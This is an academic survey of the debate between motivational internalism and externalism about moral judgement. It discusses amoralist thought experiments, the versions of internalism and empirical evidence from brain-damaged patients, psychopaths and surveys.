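Tresan argues that the usual intuitions in favour of internalism do not show that moral opinions consist of motivating attitudes. If we refuse to say that a completely indifferent person has moral opinions, our concept of a moral opinion may be enough to explain why.

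This makes the charge of triviality more serious, even for versions with no condition. If a planet drifted away from its star, we would stop calling it a planet, but the rock would be the same. Suppose we combine the non-constitutional idea with simple internalism, and Mara then loses her inclination to return the wallet. She no longer makes a moral judgement, but the theory allows her to keep a belief with the same content, which would still be true if it was true before. The necessary link affects only how we classify her state of mind, so she could still recognise that keeping the wallet is wrong without being moved. Constitutional versions, if correct, exclude that possibility because the motivation is part of the nature of the judgement.

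The versions therefore disagree about who can make a moral judgement without any motivation to act on it.

| Version | Necessary link | Unmotivated judge it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mackie's Plato | Whoever knows the Good pursues it against any contrary inclination | Someone with a moral opinion, even a correct one, who does not know the Good |
| Simple internalism | Whoever judges that she morally ought to act has at least some motivation to do so | Nobody |
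| Conditional: psychologically normal | The same link, for anyone whose psychology is normal | Someone with severe depression or apathy |
| Conditional: practically rational | Whoever makes the judgement has some motivation or is practically irrational | Someone whose desires conflict with her own belief about what she would want if fully rational |
| Conditional: morally perceptive | The same link, for anyone who truly sees what the situation requires | Someone who reaches the right verdict without seeing the situation as a virtuous person does |
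| Deferred: the agent's own history | Motivation accompanies this judgement or connected judgements of hers, perhaps earlier ones | Someone who used to care and has stopped |
| Deferred: communal | Motivation accompanies connected judgements in her community | Someone who has never cared but lives among people who do |
| Non-constitutional | A belief counts as a moral judgement only if motivation accompanies it in the required way | Whoever the accompanying version allows, and also someone who holds a belief with the same content that does not count as a moral judgement |

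## The amoralist: can someone judge sincerely and not care?

The main argument for externalism starts from a person who could not exist if simple internalism were true, such as a Mara who sincerely judges that she ought to return the wallet but has no inclination whatever to do it. Externalists reason as follows:

1. We can coherently conceive of an amoralist like this.
2. Whatever we can coherently conceive is conceptually possible.
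3. Therefore the concept of moral judgement does not guarantee that motivation comes with it.

The argument is valid, and the amoralist may be real or imaginary. Most of the dispute concerns the first premise. According to Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, the person in a genuine counterexample must be competent with moral concepts, judge sincerely, and completely lack the motivation to act on that judgement. Internalists have challenged all three conditions.

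### Patrick and the depressed mother

David Brink's amoralist accepts that morality requires something of her and asks why she should care. Brink argued that externalists can take her question seriously, while internalists must deny that anyone could accept a moral requirement and still ask it.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir described a fuller case in 1999, which Bromwich retells in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*. Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger because she thought it was right. She meets Patrick, who could give similar help at no apparent risk but has not tried. When she appeals to his compassion, he wearily replies that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. She then tells him that he has a moral obligation to help and that the injustice is enormous. He readily agrees, but still cannot be bothered. She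 points out how little he would have to sacrifice, and he answers that the sacrifice is not really the issue. He shows no regret afterwards.

If Mara keeps the wallet, her debt may simply have outweighed a weak wish to return it. That explanation is less plausible for Patrick, who has almost no reason not to help.

Other externalists appeal to depression and exhaustion. Michael Stocker listed conditions that drain people's enthusiasm for morality, and Alfred Mele made a similar argument from listlessness. Bromwich gives the example of a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes it is wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to feed the baby regularly. Most of us would say she knows what she ought to do.

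Milevski replies that failing to act does not show a complete lack of motivation. The mother may have some motivation that her illness prevents her from acting on, and nobody yet has a reliable way to show that she has none. He adds that externalists who merely assert that she has none assume what they need to prove.

This is a serious obstacle to refuting internalism with real people, but the first premise requires only that an amoralist be conceivable. Difficulty in imagining one doesn't prove much either, as Milevski himself accepts. Some philosophers thought that pain was unpleasant as a conceptual truth, until researchers described pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with damage to part of the brain feel pain but are indifferent to it.

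Internalists can also say that Patrick has a slight motivation that never shows. In *The indifference argument*, Zangwill (2006) compares them to psychological egoists, who explain away every apparent act of altruism by supposing a hidden selfish desire. One can always suppose a hidden motive, but without independent evidence for it, the supposition serves only to protect the theory.

### Inverted commas

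R. M. Hare questioned the amoralist's sincerity. He suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that when Patrick says he ought to help, he means only that other people call helping right. People do sometimes talk like this, as when an atheist warns a visitor that eating before sunset is a sin, meaning that the hosts regard it as one.

The suggestion does not fit every case. Zangwill once met a mercenary who insisted that his work was genuinely wrong, and not just what people conventionally call "wrong". He was more concerned with looking after himself. An amoralist might also disagree with everyone around her. Suppose Mara concludes that buying leather is wrong, although nobody she knows thinks so, and then buys a pair of leather shoes without a qualm. She cannot be reporting her community's opinion, because her community disagrees with her.

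According to Wallace (2001), Svavarsdóttir replies to Hare that the inverted-commas reading is not the most natural way to understand a moral cynic. She argues that we should therefore adopt it only if we have independent grounds for thinking that nobody can acknowledge a moral requirement without being moved, and that Hare's suggestion does not supply those grounds.

### Colour words, sofas and blame

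Smith thinks that amoralists are sincere but lack the concepts they are trying to use. At best, he says, "they try to make moral judgements but fail". In *The Moral Problem* he compares them to a woman, blind from birth, with a device that turns the light reflected by surfaces into signals on her skin. She learns to call ripe tomatoes red as reliably as sighted people do. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered colour words, while others think that mastery requires the capacity for the right visual experiences. Both sides accept that she is reliable, so her reliability cannot settle the matter. Smith argues that an amoralist's accurate use of "wrong" likewise cannot show mastery of the word.

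The analogy explains what internalists think is missing, but it gives no reason to believe that understanding moral words depends on motivation in the way that understanding colour words depends on visual experience. The blind woman would plausibly learn what red looks like if she gained her sight, but it is less clear that Patrick would learn anything new about his obligation if he began to care about persecuted strangers.

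It is even harder to argue that someone lacks moral concepts when some of her moral judgements move her and others don't. *Internalism and the part-time moralist* (2001) claims that such people are a greater problem for internalists than amoralists are. If Mara's judgements about cruelty move her but her judgements about property do not, she is more like a sighted person than like the blind woman. Smith could still call her irrational when she is unmoved, but he could not plausibly say that she has never grasped what "wrong" means.

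Bromwich defends the idea behind Smith's reply with a different example. She argues that the plausible part of an amoralist story is that a person can correctly sort acts into right and wrong without being moved. Internalists can accept this, because they deny that correct sorting is enough for understanding. To show that this denial is not special pleading, Bromwich adapts an example from Tyler Burge and names its character Albert. Albert applies the word "sofa" reliably but comes to believe that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts. He admits that people have sat on some of them, but thinks that most would collapse if someone sat on them. He can still pick out sofas, although he does not understand what a sofa is.

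But Albert's strange remarks reveal his mistake, whereas an amoralist may say only sensible things about morality. Bromwich accepts this difference. She replies that internalists can use their other commitments to explain why a lack of motivation alone shows that someone has not made a moral judgement. Non-cognitivists can say that the judgement is a desire-like state, and anti-Humeans can say that it is the kind of belief that motivates by itself. Neither view follows from internalism, so neither explanation is circular.

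Non-cognitivists commonly use internalism to argue that moral judgements are not beliefs, and anyone who does this cannot then use non-cognitivism to dismiss Patrick. Bromwich's defence is available to people who have separate grounds for their theory of moral judgement. They can keep simple internalism despite the amoralist, but they still need an argument that it is true.

Skorupski (2001) tests Patrick's understanding by asking what he thinks about blame. Anyone who fails in a duty is blameworthy, and if Patrick denies this, we may doubt that he grasps what an obligation is. But it is unreasonable to blame someone for doing what he had most reason to do. If Patrick accepts both points, he must conclude that he has most reason to help. Even then he might ask why that should matter to him, and Skorupski thinks there may be no answer. If Patrick rejects the second point, he probably sees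 blame as only a useful way of managing people, and it is then debatable whether he understands blameworthiness.

Skorupski nevertheless counts Patrick as a convincing counterexample to internalism. Svavarsdóttir (2001) is unsure about both links in the argument. She asks whether it is incoherent to think that people have duties but that blaming them is always unreasonable. If this is coherent, a person's views about blame are a poor test of whether he understands duty.

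### A community that nobody's morality has ever moved

Björklund and colleagues describe someone who says that a life of service is good and was once motivated to live one, but who no longer cares about anyone except herself. She might be an aid worker who, after twenty years, feels nothing about whether the food arrives. As with the Mara who used to return lost property, her past makes it easier to believe that she still thinks such a life is good. Even Patrick has a moral past, since Svavarsdóttir says, in a passage Zangwill quotes, that he has "long ago rid himself of any aspiration to live by moral standards".

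Dreier, Lenman and Matthew Bedke conclude that amoralists make sense only against a background of people who are moved by their moral judgements. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman asks what a belief that something is good amounts to in someone who could not care less about it, and how she differs from someone without the belief. Patrick does differ, because he can predict what Virginia will condemn, follow her arguments, and correct her if she misjudges a case. But these abilities belong to a practice that other people keep going because they care about it.

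We can remove this background by imagining an island whose inhabitants apply the word "wrong" to theft, lying and cruelty, much as we do, but have never had any inclination to avoid what they call wrong. They sort acts into right and wrong as a botanist sorts leaves, and they neither teach their children to be honest nor feel any urge to stop a thief.

Internalists of this kind conclude that the islanders make no moral judgements, and that it would be a mistake to translate their word as "wrong". On Dreier's theory of reference, the islanders have no attitudes that could give "wrong" its moral meaning. Their disagreements would also be peculiar. When we argue about whether a kind lie is wrong, we are usually arguing about whether to tell it. Two islanders could disagree about how to classify the lie, but neither would think the answer had any bearing on what to do.

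Externalists such as Joshua Gert and Mele reply that they can imagine amoralists without any such background. On their view, the islanders have moral beliefs but lack a desire that most people have. An externalist can add that the story is hard to believe because people would be unlikely to invent and preserve a vocabulary they had no use for. Our reluctance to believe in the islanders might therefore reflect what we know about how languages develop rather than a contradiction in the story. Bedke suspects that externalists find the case imaginable only because they tacitly assume the background of motivation they claim to have removed.

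Neither side can prove its interpretation, but the island seems to be better evidence for internalism than any example involving a single person. It supports only a link between moral judgement and motivation somewhere in the community, though, so Mara could still make moral judgements and be indifferent to them. Tresan would add that the island might show only which beliefs we are willing to call moral.

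### From conceivable to possible

Johnson (2001) thinks we cannot yet tell whether Patrick's story is coherent, because that depends on how we fill in the details. Svavarsdóttir reports that Patrick agreed with Virginia, but she does not give their conversation. A story told without such details can seem coherent when it is not. Lewis Carroll, for example, could write that a cat vanished and left its smile behind, although nobody could depict this in detail.

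But Patrick seems just as coherent when we fill in the details. We can have him explain exactly what makes the persecution unjust, point out a flaw in Virginia's reasoning, and judge correctly which of two refugees has the stronger claim to his help. None of this contradicts his indifference. Internalists can still deny that he understands what he is saying, but that returns them to the dispute about the first premise.

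The conclusion is also limited to what our concepts guarantee. Water that is not H2O may be conceivable, but chemists discovered that water is H2O. Some internalists similarly think empirical research might reveal that moral judgement is by its nature linked to motivation. They can accept that amoralists are conceivable, and only evidence about real people could refute their view.

### Caring less than other people

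Zangwill thinks that externalists have relied too much on people who do not care about morality at all. Ordinary people care about it to very different degrees, even when they agree about what it requires. He therefore directs his indifference argument at the claim that how confident someone is that she ought to do something determines how strongly she wants to do it. If this were true, two people equally confident that they ought to return a wallet would have equally strong moral motives to return it, and one person's motive could not weaken while her confidence stayed the same.

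Zangwill gives three real cases. The first is the mercenary. The second is a drunk driver who killed two girls and then told the police to look at the state of his car. The third is Zangwill himself, who says he cares less about morality before his morning coffee. He argues that the best explanation for such variation is a desire that is distinct from moral belief and can change independently of it.

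He distinguishes these people from those who care about morality but care more about something else. Foot described hosts who give their guests too much to drink although they know they ought not to. These hosts might care about morality as much as anyone does, but care even more about hospitality. The mercenary differs from them because his moral motivation is itself weak.

The mercenary is the most convincing of the three cases because he said what he believed. The driver's remark shows his priorities but not his moral beliefs, and Zangwill admits that his own introspection before coffee may be unreliable. Zangwill points out that mercenaries have been common throughout history, and that the Black Prince hired 12,000 of them, but this shows only that many men fought for pay, not that they thought it was wrong.

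A simple internalist can accept all of these cases, because she claims only that some motivation accompanies moral judgement. She could say that the judgement always supplies some minimum motivation and that other desires account for the variation. Zangwill's explanation is simpler because it needs only the desires. This is a reason to prefer externalism, but not a counterexample to simple internalism.

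Korsgaard and Rachel Cohon argue instead that people who are unmoved by their moral judgements are irrational. Zangwill agrees that this may be true of depressed people, but the mercenary was calm, cheerful and articulate. Zangwill adds that if a philosopher told the mercenary he was violating some richer standard of rationality, he could shrug that off too. This doesn't answer Smith, who claims that such a person is irrational, not that he would mind being told so. Zangwill's better reply is that we need evidence that a failure of reason explains the mercenary's weak motivation better than a weak desire does.

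Zangwill also distinguishes indifference from cynicism, which is an opinion about morality. A cynic may think morality does not matter yet devote herself to worthy causes, while someone else may think it supremely important yet hardly care about it. He finds the same variation in people's concern for their own interests. Mozart, for example, pursued music near the end of his life even though it harmed his health. If Zangwill is right, even someone who acts only on prudential considerations needs a desire for her own future good, because knowing what is good for her does not guarantee that she will want it.

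### Who has to prove what

Svavarsdóttir presents Patrick's conduct as something to explain, and her main argument does not depend on persuading anyone that he is an amoralist. He may be insincere, he may have a hidden motive, or he may mean what he says and not care. Externalists can take all three explanations seriously, but internalists must rule out the third as incoherent. She holds that anyone who rules out an explanation that is not obviously defective must justify doing so. Internalists cannot do this by assuming that moral judgement is necessarily linked to motivation, because that is the point in dispute.

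Johnson objects that we should judge a hypothesis by how well it explains a whole pattern of behaviour. If internalism explains the usual pattern best, one odd case does not make externalism a serious rival again. Svavarsdóttir replies that investigators often explain single events, such as the collapse of a bridge. She does not deny that patterns matter, but she objects that internalists dismiss one explanation before comparing it with the others.

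Johnson also argues that Virginia's behaviour makes sense only if internalism is true. She can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she appeals to his obligations. This would be pointless unless she thought moral considerations could move him by themselves. Svavarsdóttir suspects that many of us give up on people like Patrick. If Virginia persists, she may hope that describing the cruelty will make him respond emotionally. She might also believe that moral considerations can move people without believing that they always must, which is enough to make her efforts reasonable.

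Bromwich tries to shift the burden of proof to externalists with the example of Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then does. Internalists can accept that a separate desire to be moral moved her. Bromwich says externalists must reject the explanation that her judgement necessarily motivated her, so it is now they who exclude a hypothesis.

The two cases are less alike than they seem. Externalists can accept that Patricia's judgement moved her without a further desire. Their view requires only that it could have failed to do so, and nothing in her conduct rules that out. Skorupski, for example, rejects internalism but thinks that moral judgements quite often motivate by themselves. Bromwich's objection has more force against externalists who insist that a separate desire is always necessary.

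Svavarsdóttir's argument therefore establishes, without refuting internalism, that philosophers cannot reject a theory of moral judgement just because it allows for Patrick. They must first show that the best account of moral concepts rules him out.

### More than one concept of moral judgement

Francén proposed in 2010 that philosophers may disagree about Patrick because they have different concepts of moral judgement. Internalists and externalists might then each be right about the state they call a moral judgement. Zangwill illustrates this with two invented terms, "Yoral judgements", which by definition include motivation, and "Zoral judgements", which do not. He says it is an empirical question which kind people actually make.

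Vigani (2016), in *Moral Judgments and Motivation*, offers another explanation of why so many of us have both internalist and externalist intuitions. She suggests that only judgements about what to do here and now necessarily motivate. A student in an ethics class may conclude that it would be right to push a large man off a bridge to save several other people, but with no bridge in sight, her conclusion need not move her. Following the psychologist Augusto Blasi, Vigani explains that someone who judges what to do here and now sees the act as necessary to remain true to herself.

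This explains the student but not Patrick, who could help a persecuted stranger now. He seems able to agree that he ought to help and still not think that his identity depends on it.

If people have different concepts of moral judgement, part of the argument about Patrick is about what "moral judgement" means. But he can apparently identify the wrong act and explain what makes it wrong, and still not care. An internalist who refuses to call his state of mind a moral judgement has not shown that Patrick is ignorant of any moral fact.

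### Which versions the amoralist refutes

An amoralist's history and circumstances determine which versions of internalism she would refute. Each person in the table makes a sincere judgement about what he or she ought to do and is unmoved by it.

| If this person is possible | These versions are false | These versions survive |
|---|---|---|
| The depressed mother, with no motivation at all | Simple internalism | Conditional versions that count her depression as abnormal, irrational or a failure of perception; deferred versions, if she or her community was once moved |
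| The aid worker who has stopped caring, in good mental health | Also the version for psychologically normal people | The version for rational people, if her indifference is irrational; the version for perceptive people, if her view of the situation has changed; deferred versions |
| Someone like Patrick who has never cared, in a community that does | Also the version that looks to the agent's own history | Communal versions; the versions for rational and perceptive people, on the same terms |
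| An islander | Also communal versions | The versions for rational and perceptive people, on the same terms |

Bromwich thinks internalists who add conditions have conceded a great deal. Once they allow that someone can sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, she finds their view hard to distinguish from externalism. The difference depends on whether a person like Patrick must have something wrong with him besides his indifference.

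Wallace describes two ways of filling in Patrick's story. In the first, Patrick accepts that his obligation is a strong reason to help but is still unmoved, perhaps because he is depressed, and this makes him irrational by his own standards. In the second, he accepts that he is obliged to help but denies that the obligation gives him any reason to. Wallace finds the second more natural, and thinks that Patrick is making no simple conceptual mistake in it. If so, Patrick raises the same problem for Smith's version as anyone else who rejects moral rationalism.

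Wallace proposes instead that people are necessarily motivated to comply with moral requirements insofar as they deliberate correctly and are otherwise rational. Neither Patrick is a counterexample to this principle, because the first is irrational and the second overlooks a genuine reason. But the principle depends on the substantive claim that moral requirements are reasons for everyone, and it allows Patrick to know what he is obliged to do without being moved to do it.

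## Evidence from patients, offenders and surveys

Most arguments about Patrick rely on what we can imagine. Some philosophers have instead looked for real people like him among criminals and patients with brain damage. If even one person sincerely judges that she ought to do something but has no motivation to do it, then such a person is possible, and simple internalism is false.

### What a real case could prove

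Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, argue that philosophers writing about moral motivation should not ignore the growing evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Pain asymbolia is an encouraging precedent for externalists. Milevski reports that patients with the condition typically smile or laugh while doctors test them with painful stimuli.

The opposing view is that no experiment can establish what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose researchers showed that Mara has no inclination to return the wallet, although she says she ought to. An externalist would call her an amoralist, while an internalist would conclude that she has not made a moral judgement. Björklund and colleagues report that Antti Kauppinen worries philosophers will interpret every such result through the concept of moral judgement they started with, so that real cases give neither side independent support.

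Researchers can investigate whether someone can tell right from wrong, explain the difference, and still be unmoved, even if they disagree about what to call her state of mind.

Psychologists usually measure motivation by how quickly, forcefully and persistently people act. Milevski points out that these methods all depend on the person doing something, so they are unlikely to show that she has no motivation at all. Asking her is not much better, because people often misunderstand their own motives or hide embarrassing ones.

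### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Damage in adulthood to the ventromedial (VM) prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, can cause what neurologists call acquired sociopathy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull. A more recent patient, EVR, was a successful professional with a wife and two children until surgeons removed part of this region in 1975. He remained highly intelligent, but he could no longer plan or do his job properly and went through two divorces.

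Patients like EVR do well on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning. They also reason normally about moral problems and mostly reach the same conclusions as other people. But their bodies respond differently to emotionally charged pictures. Emotional arousal normally makes people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. When the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his team showed such patients these pictures, their skin conductance did not rise as it usually does.

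Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, used these findings to present internalists with a dilemma. If they restrict their thesis to rational people, she says, it is trivial and not even specifically about morality, since it would apply equally to judgements about how best to invest one's savings. They could instead claim that moral beliefs, unlike others, necessarily motivate because of their content. Roskies thinks this claim is substantive but false, because VM patients, whom she calls "walking counterexamples", have normal moral beliefs and no inclination to act on them.

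According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roskies takes the missing skin response as evidence that motivation is missing too. This is the weakest step in her argument, because a skin response measures arousal, and looking at a picture does not require the patient to decide anything. He might look calmly at a photograph of a disaster and still have a slight inclination to return a lost wallet, which is all that simple internalism requires.

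#### Are the patients really unmotivated?

Kennett and Fine argue in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?* that the evidence does not undermine internalism. According to Milevski, one of their objections is that the moral tests asked patients only about hypothetical situations involving other people. Internalism concerns a person's judgements about what she herself ought to do, and people tend to reason more maturely about other people's dilemmas than about their own. A patient who says that a man in a story ought to return a wallet may not judge that he ought to return one he finds himself. Vigani's distinction between judgements about what to do here and now and other moral judgements supports this objection.

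Neuropsychologists also generally think that VM damage impairs decision-making as a whole, not moral motivation in particular. EVR damaged his own life as well as his family's, so he is a poor model for an agent who ignores morality and looks after her own interests.

Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, offers internalists another explanation, based on the patients' desires for greater and more immediate rewards. Someone with an unusually strong desire for money now might feel some pull towards honesty and still keep the wallet, just as he would if he felt no pull at all.

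These patients do not always behave badly, either. People who suffer the damage early in life are sometimes violent, whereas those who suffer it as adults are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the adults' moral judgements may still motivate them to some degree, or that the adults may have kept the habits they formed before the injury. Only the first explanation would help internalists, and we cannot tell from the existing evidence which is correct.

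#### Do they have moral beliefs?

Michael Cholbi instead defends internalism by doubting that the patients believe what they say. He accepts that they understand moral concepts, reason normally and lack motivation, but suggests that they might be reasoning from suppositions. Someone can reason that if slavery is wrong then selling people is wrong too, without believing that slavery is wrong.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that conditional reasoning cannot explain the patients' answers. A patient who is asked whether it is wrong to sell human beings says yes, as most people do. He could not give that answer without holding that slavery is wrong, or something similar. Cholbi could say that the patient merely supposes this, but would then have to explain why patients suppose exactly what other people believe, and why an injury would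 turn their old beliefs into suppositions.

Cholbi also argues that the patients' behaviour is evidence that they lack the moral beliefs they profess, since people with a given belief characteristically behave in certain ways. Roskies replies that if "characteristically" means "always", Cholbi is assuming internalism, the thesis in dispute. If it means "usually", there can be exceptions, and VM patients may be among them.

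His most unusual argument is that VM patients cannot reliably report their own moral beliefs because they have trouble attributing such beliefs to other people. Roskies objects that we can often recognise a belief in ourselves that we would have no grounds to attribute to anyone else. Fermat knew that he believed his last theorem, although he had no reason to think that anybody else did. VM patients fail a test of recognising social blunders, which requires them to work out how a remark will make someone feel, but they pass the ordinary tests of understanding that others can have false beliefs.

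On Roskies's account, we need the VM cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. It normally connects our thinking about moral questions with the brain systems responsible for emotion and motivation, and damage breaks that connection. This would explain why people injured in childhood fail to learn moral concepts while people injured later retain them. She compares those injured later to people with hippocampal damage, who struggle to form new memories but can still recall their earlier lives. We still accept that these people believe what they say about where they grew up.

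If this account is correct, moral beliefs motivate healthy people because of how their brains are wired, and the wiring could have been different. Internalists find this part of her argument the hardest to answer. But the account is a working model, and it assumes that the broken connection leaves the patients without any moral motivation, which their skin responses do not establish.

The patients' moral opinions are not entirely normal either. An earlier study of six patients found them unusually willing to approve of seriously harming one person to save several others, although their answers to many other dilemmas were ordinary. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected to how the researchers had classified the dilemmas. Koenigs, Young and colleagues reanalysed the data using the critics' classification and confirmed their conclusion (*Koenigs et al. reply*, 2008). This finding weakens Roskies's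 reply to Cholbi, which relies on the patients giving the same answers as everyone else. It does not show that the patients lack moral beliefs, since many healthy utilitarians would agree with them.

Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett go further and argue that moral judgement requires moral agency, which requires the ability to imagine oneself in the past and in possible futures. On their view, someone who has lost this ability cannot make moral judgements. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* replies that it is implausible to require agency for judgement. A man who cannot remember yesterday or imagine tomorrow may be unable to run his life, but he can apparently still think that the nurse who slapped him did wrong.

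According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roskies acknowledged in 2003 that some versions of internalism might be consistent with the evidence from patients, and she wrote in 2007 that this evidence was inconclusive because nobody had yet run the best-designed tests. A better test would give patients real choices that affected other people, ask what they thought they ought to do, and check for weak inclinations as well as completed actions.

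#### Depression

Depressed people would be better candidates in one respect, because there is little reason to doubt their understanding or sincerity. Milevski cites evidence that they may even perceive some situations more accurately than other people do. But Cholbi suggests that a belief that acting is futile may outweigh their moral motivation. A depressed woman may want to visit her sick father but stay in bed because she is convinced the visit would do no good. The clinical evidence therefore gives little support to the externalist's description of the depressed mother, though it does not show that such a person is impossible.

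### Psychopaths and conventional rules

Psychopaths seem closer to Patrick than EVR does, since many of them harm others without apparent remorse. Researchers usually test whether psychopaths understand morality by checking whether they distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most people, including young children, think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it.

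In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of British secure hospitals. The other inmates distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which are wrong only because a rule forbids them. The psychopaths tended to say that both kinds of act would be wrong even if the rules allowed them. They were also less likely to mention the harm to a victim when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair later found that children with psychopathic tendencies also had a weaker grasp of the distinction.

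Kennett and Fine conclude from findings like these that psychopaths make moral judgements only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. Milevski adds evidence that psychopaths have trouble with evaluative language more generally. In one experiment, they recognised that "a man running from a monster" and "a man surfing on a large wave" both had emotional connotations, but rated both as positive.

Blair's patients may have condemned every offence as strongly as possible because they wanted to leave a secure hospital. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) ruled out this strategy by giving 109 imprisoned offenders a list of acts, telling them that half were moral wrongs, and asking which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did on this task, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did.

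This is better evidence than Blair's because the sample was larger and the task harder to manipulate, so Blair's result is no longer a good reason to deny that psychopaths can know right from wrong. But the evidence does not show that psychopaths understand morality as well as other people do. An offender could pass by predicting what ordinary people call morally wrong, which is what he is doing on Hare's inverted-commas reading.

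Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found in 2010 that psychopaths, like healthy people and other delinquents, judged impersonal harm more permissible than harm caused by direct personal contact. They concluded that psychopaths know the difference between right and wrong but do not care about it. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement.

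Milevski is not persuaded that this threatens internalism. He thinks that someone who makes moral judgements "knowingly but uncaringly" comes close to making them insincerely, because such a person professes standards he does not accept. But sincerity requires only that you believe what you say. A smoker can sincerely say that smoking shortens lives without caring that it does. Milevski would have to explain why moral beliefs are different without assuming that they must motivate.

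His better objection is that none of these studies establishes a complete lack of moral motivation. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and a man who robs people without remorse might still feel some reluctance to rob his brother. The experiments tested what offenders knew, and the researchers inferred the offenders' indifference mostly from their diagnosis.

The disagreement may also depend on treating moral judgement as something that people either have or lack. Kumar (2016), in *Psychopathy and internalism*, proposes that we treat it as a natural kind, a category we discover by investigation, like a species. On the account he favours, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired, neither fully present nor fully absent. They are therefore not counterexamples to internalism, but Kumar thinks internalism still has a problem, because it cannot explain their deficits.

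Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, finds similar ambiguities in an argument about criminal responsibility. David Shoemaker had argued that psychopaths are not criminally responsible because their emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay replies that the argument either shifts the meaning of its terms or conflicts with the evidence. Being insensitive to a reason can mean not noticing it, or noticing it and not responding. For example, a thief may be unable to see that his victim's distress matters, or he may know that it does and steal anyway.

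### Surveys of ordinary people and philosophers

Philosophers' intuitions about amoralists may depend on the theories they already hold. To avoid this problem, Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care whether he does wrong. Most respondents said that John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. Nichols took this to count against internalism as an account of the ordinary concept of moral judgement.

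Later surveys gave less consistent results. Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found little support for the best-known versions of internalism. But when Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015) tried to repeat Nichols's study for *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions*, they got quite different answers from those Nichols reported. In further surveys, they found that people were more willing to say that an unmotivated person understands that an act is wrong than that he believes it is wrong. They concluded that most of their respondents probably had some kind of internalist conception of moral belief.

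This is puzzling, because we normally think that anyone who understands that an act is wrong also believes that it is. Perhaps people take "understands" to mean that John has the relevant information, and "believes" to mean that he accepts a moral standard as his own. If so, they regard John much as Bromwich regards the amoralist, as someone who can sort acts into right and wrong but has not made a moral judgement. The surveys would then support internalists' use of the word "belief", but would give no reason to think that John is ignorant.

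Surveys are also better suited to refuting a conceptual thesis than to supporting it. Respondents who say that John has no moral beliefs may think that moral belief requires motivation, or they may just think that psychopaths are too disturbed or too dishonest to have such beliefs. Even a unanimous result would show only how people use their concepts, not whether John's state can occur.

Professional philosophers are also divided. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 35 per cent of the main sample accepted or leaned towards internalism about moral motivation, and about 30 per cent towards externalism. The remaining 35 per cent gave other answers, such as that the question was unclear or that they were undecided. Neither side had a majority in the 2020 survey either. The question did not distinguish between versions of either view, so a follower of Smith and a defender of simple internalism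 would both have counted as internalists.

### Prinz's case for internalism

Jesse Prinz thinks the empirical evidence as a whole favours internalism. He holds that a moral judgement is a disposition to have certain emotions, and that moral judgements motivate because emotions do. If Mara judges that keeping the wallet would be wrong, she is disposed to feel guilty about keeping it. She need not feel anything when she makes the judgement, just as someone who is afraid of dogs need not be frightened when no dogs are around.

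Björklund and colleagues list the kinds of evidence Prinz uses, which include studies of how children develop morally, how people justify their moral beliefs, how they react to deliberate violations of norms, and how emotions influence their moral judgements. In a well-known experiment on emotion, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word. The subjects then condemned an act more severely if its description contained that word. Prinz also appeals to psychopaths, who in his view have weak emotions and therefore do not really possess moral concepts.

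The experiments on disgust are less impressive than they once seemed. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined the results of many such studies and found a very small average effect, which disappeared when they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The evidence from psychopaths is also weaker if Aharoni and his colleagues are right that offenders' psychopathy scores do not predict whether they can identify moral wrongs.

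A more general objection is that emotion might accompany moral judgement without being part of it. Mara's guilt at the thought of keeping the wallet could help cause her judgement, result from it, or constitute it. Studies that find people's emotions and verdicts changing together are compatible with all three possibilities. Roskies offers a specific alternative to Prinz's model. She holds that moral beliefs normally trigger emotions through the VM cortex. If she is right, we would expect healthy people to feel something when they make a moral judgement, but to keep the belief if an injury cut the connection.

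Evidence from VM patients should help decide between the two theories, because these patients seem to make moral judgements without the usual emotions. Prinz replies that the evidence for this is not decisive. He has a point, since a weak skin response to pictures does not show that a person has lost every disposition to feel guilty. But his reply also makes his own theory hard to test. If a patient can look emotionless, behave badly and still count as disposed to feel guilty, it is hard to see what would show that the disposition was missing.

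Even if moral judgements consist of emotional dispositions, Prinz must also explain why they always motivate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder and others reviewed the neuroscience and found that the brain's emotional system is closely linked to the system behind voluntary action but distinct from it. So unless emotions consist partly of desires, a person could have the emotion without the motivation. Mara might feel guilty about the wallet and have no inclination to give it back.

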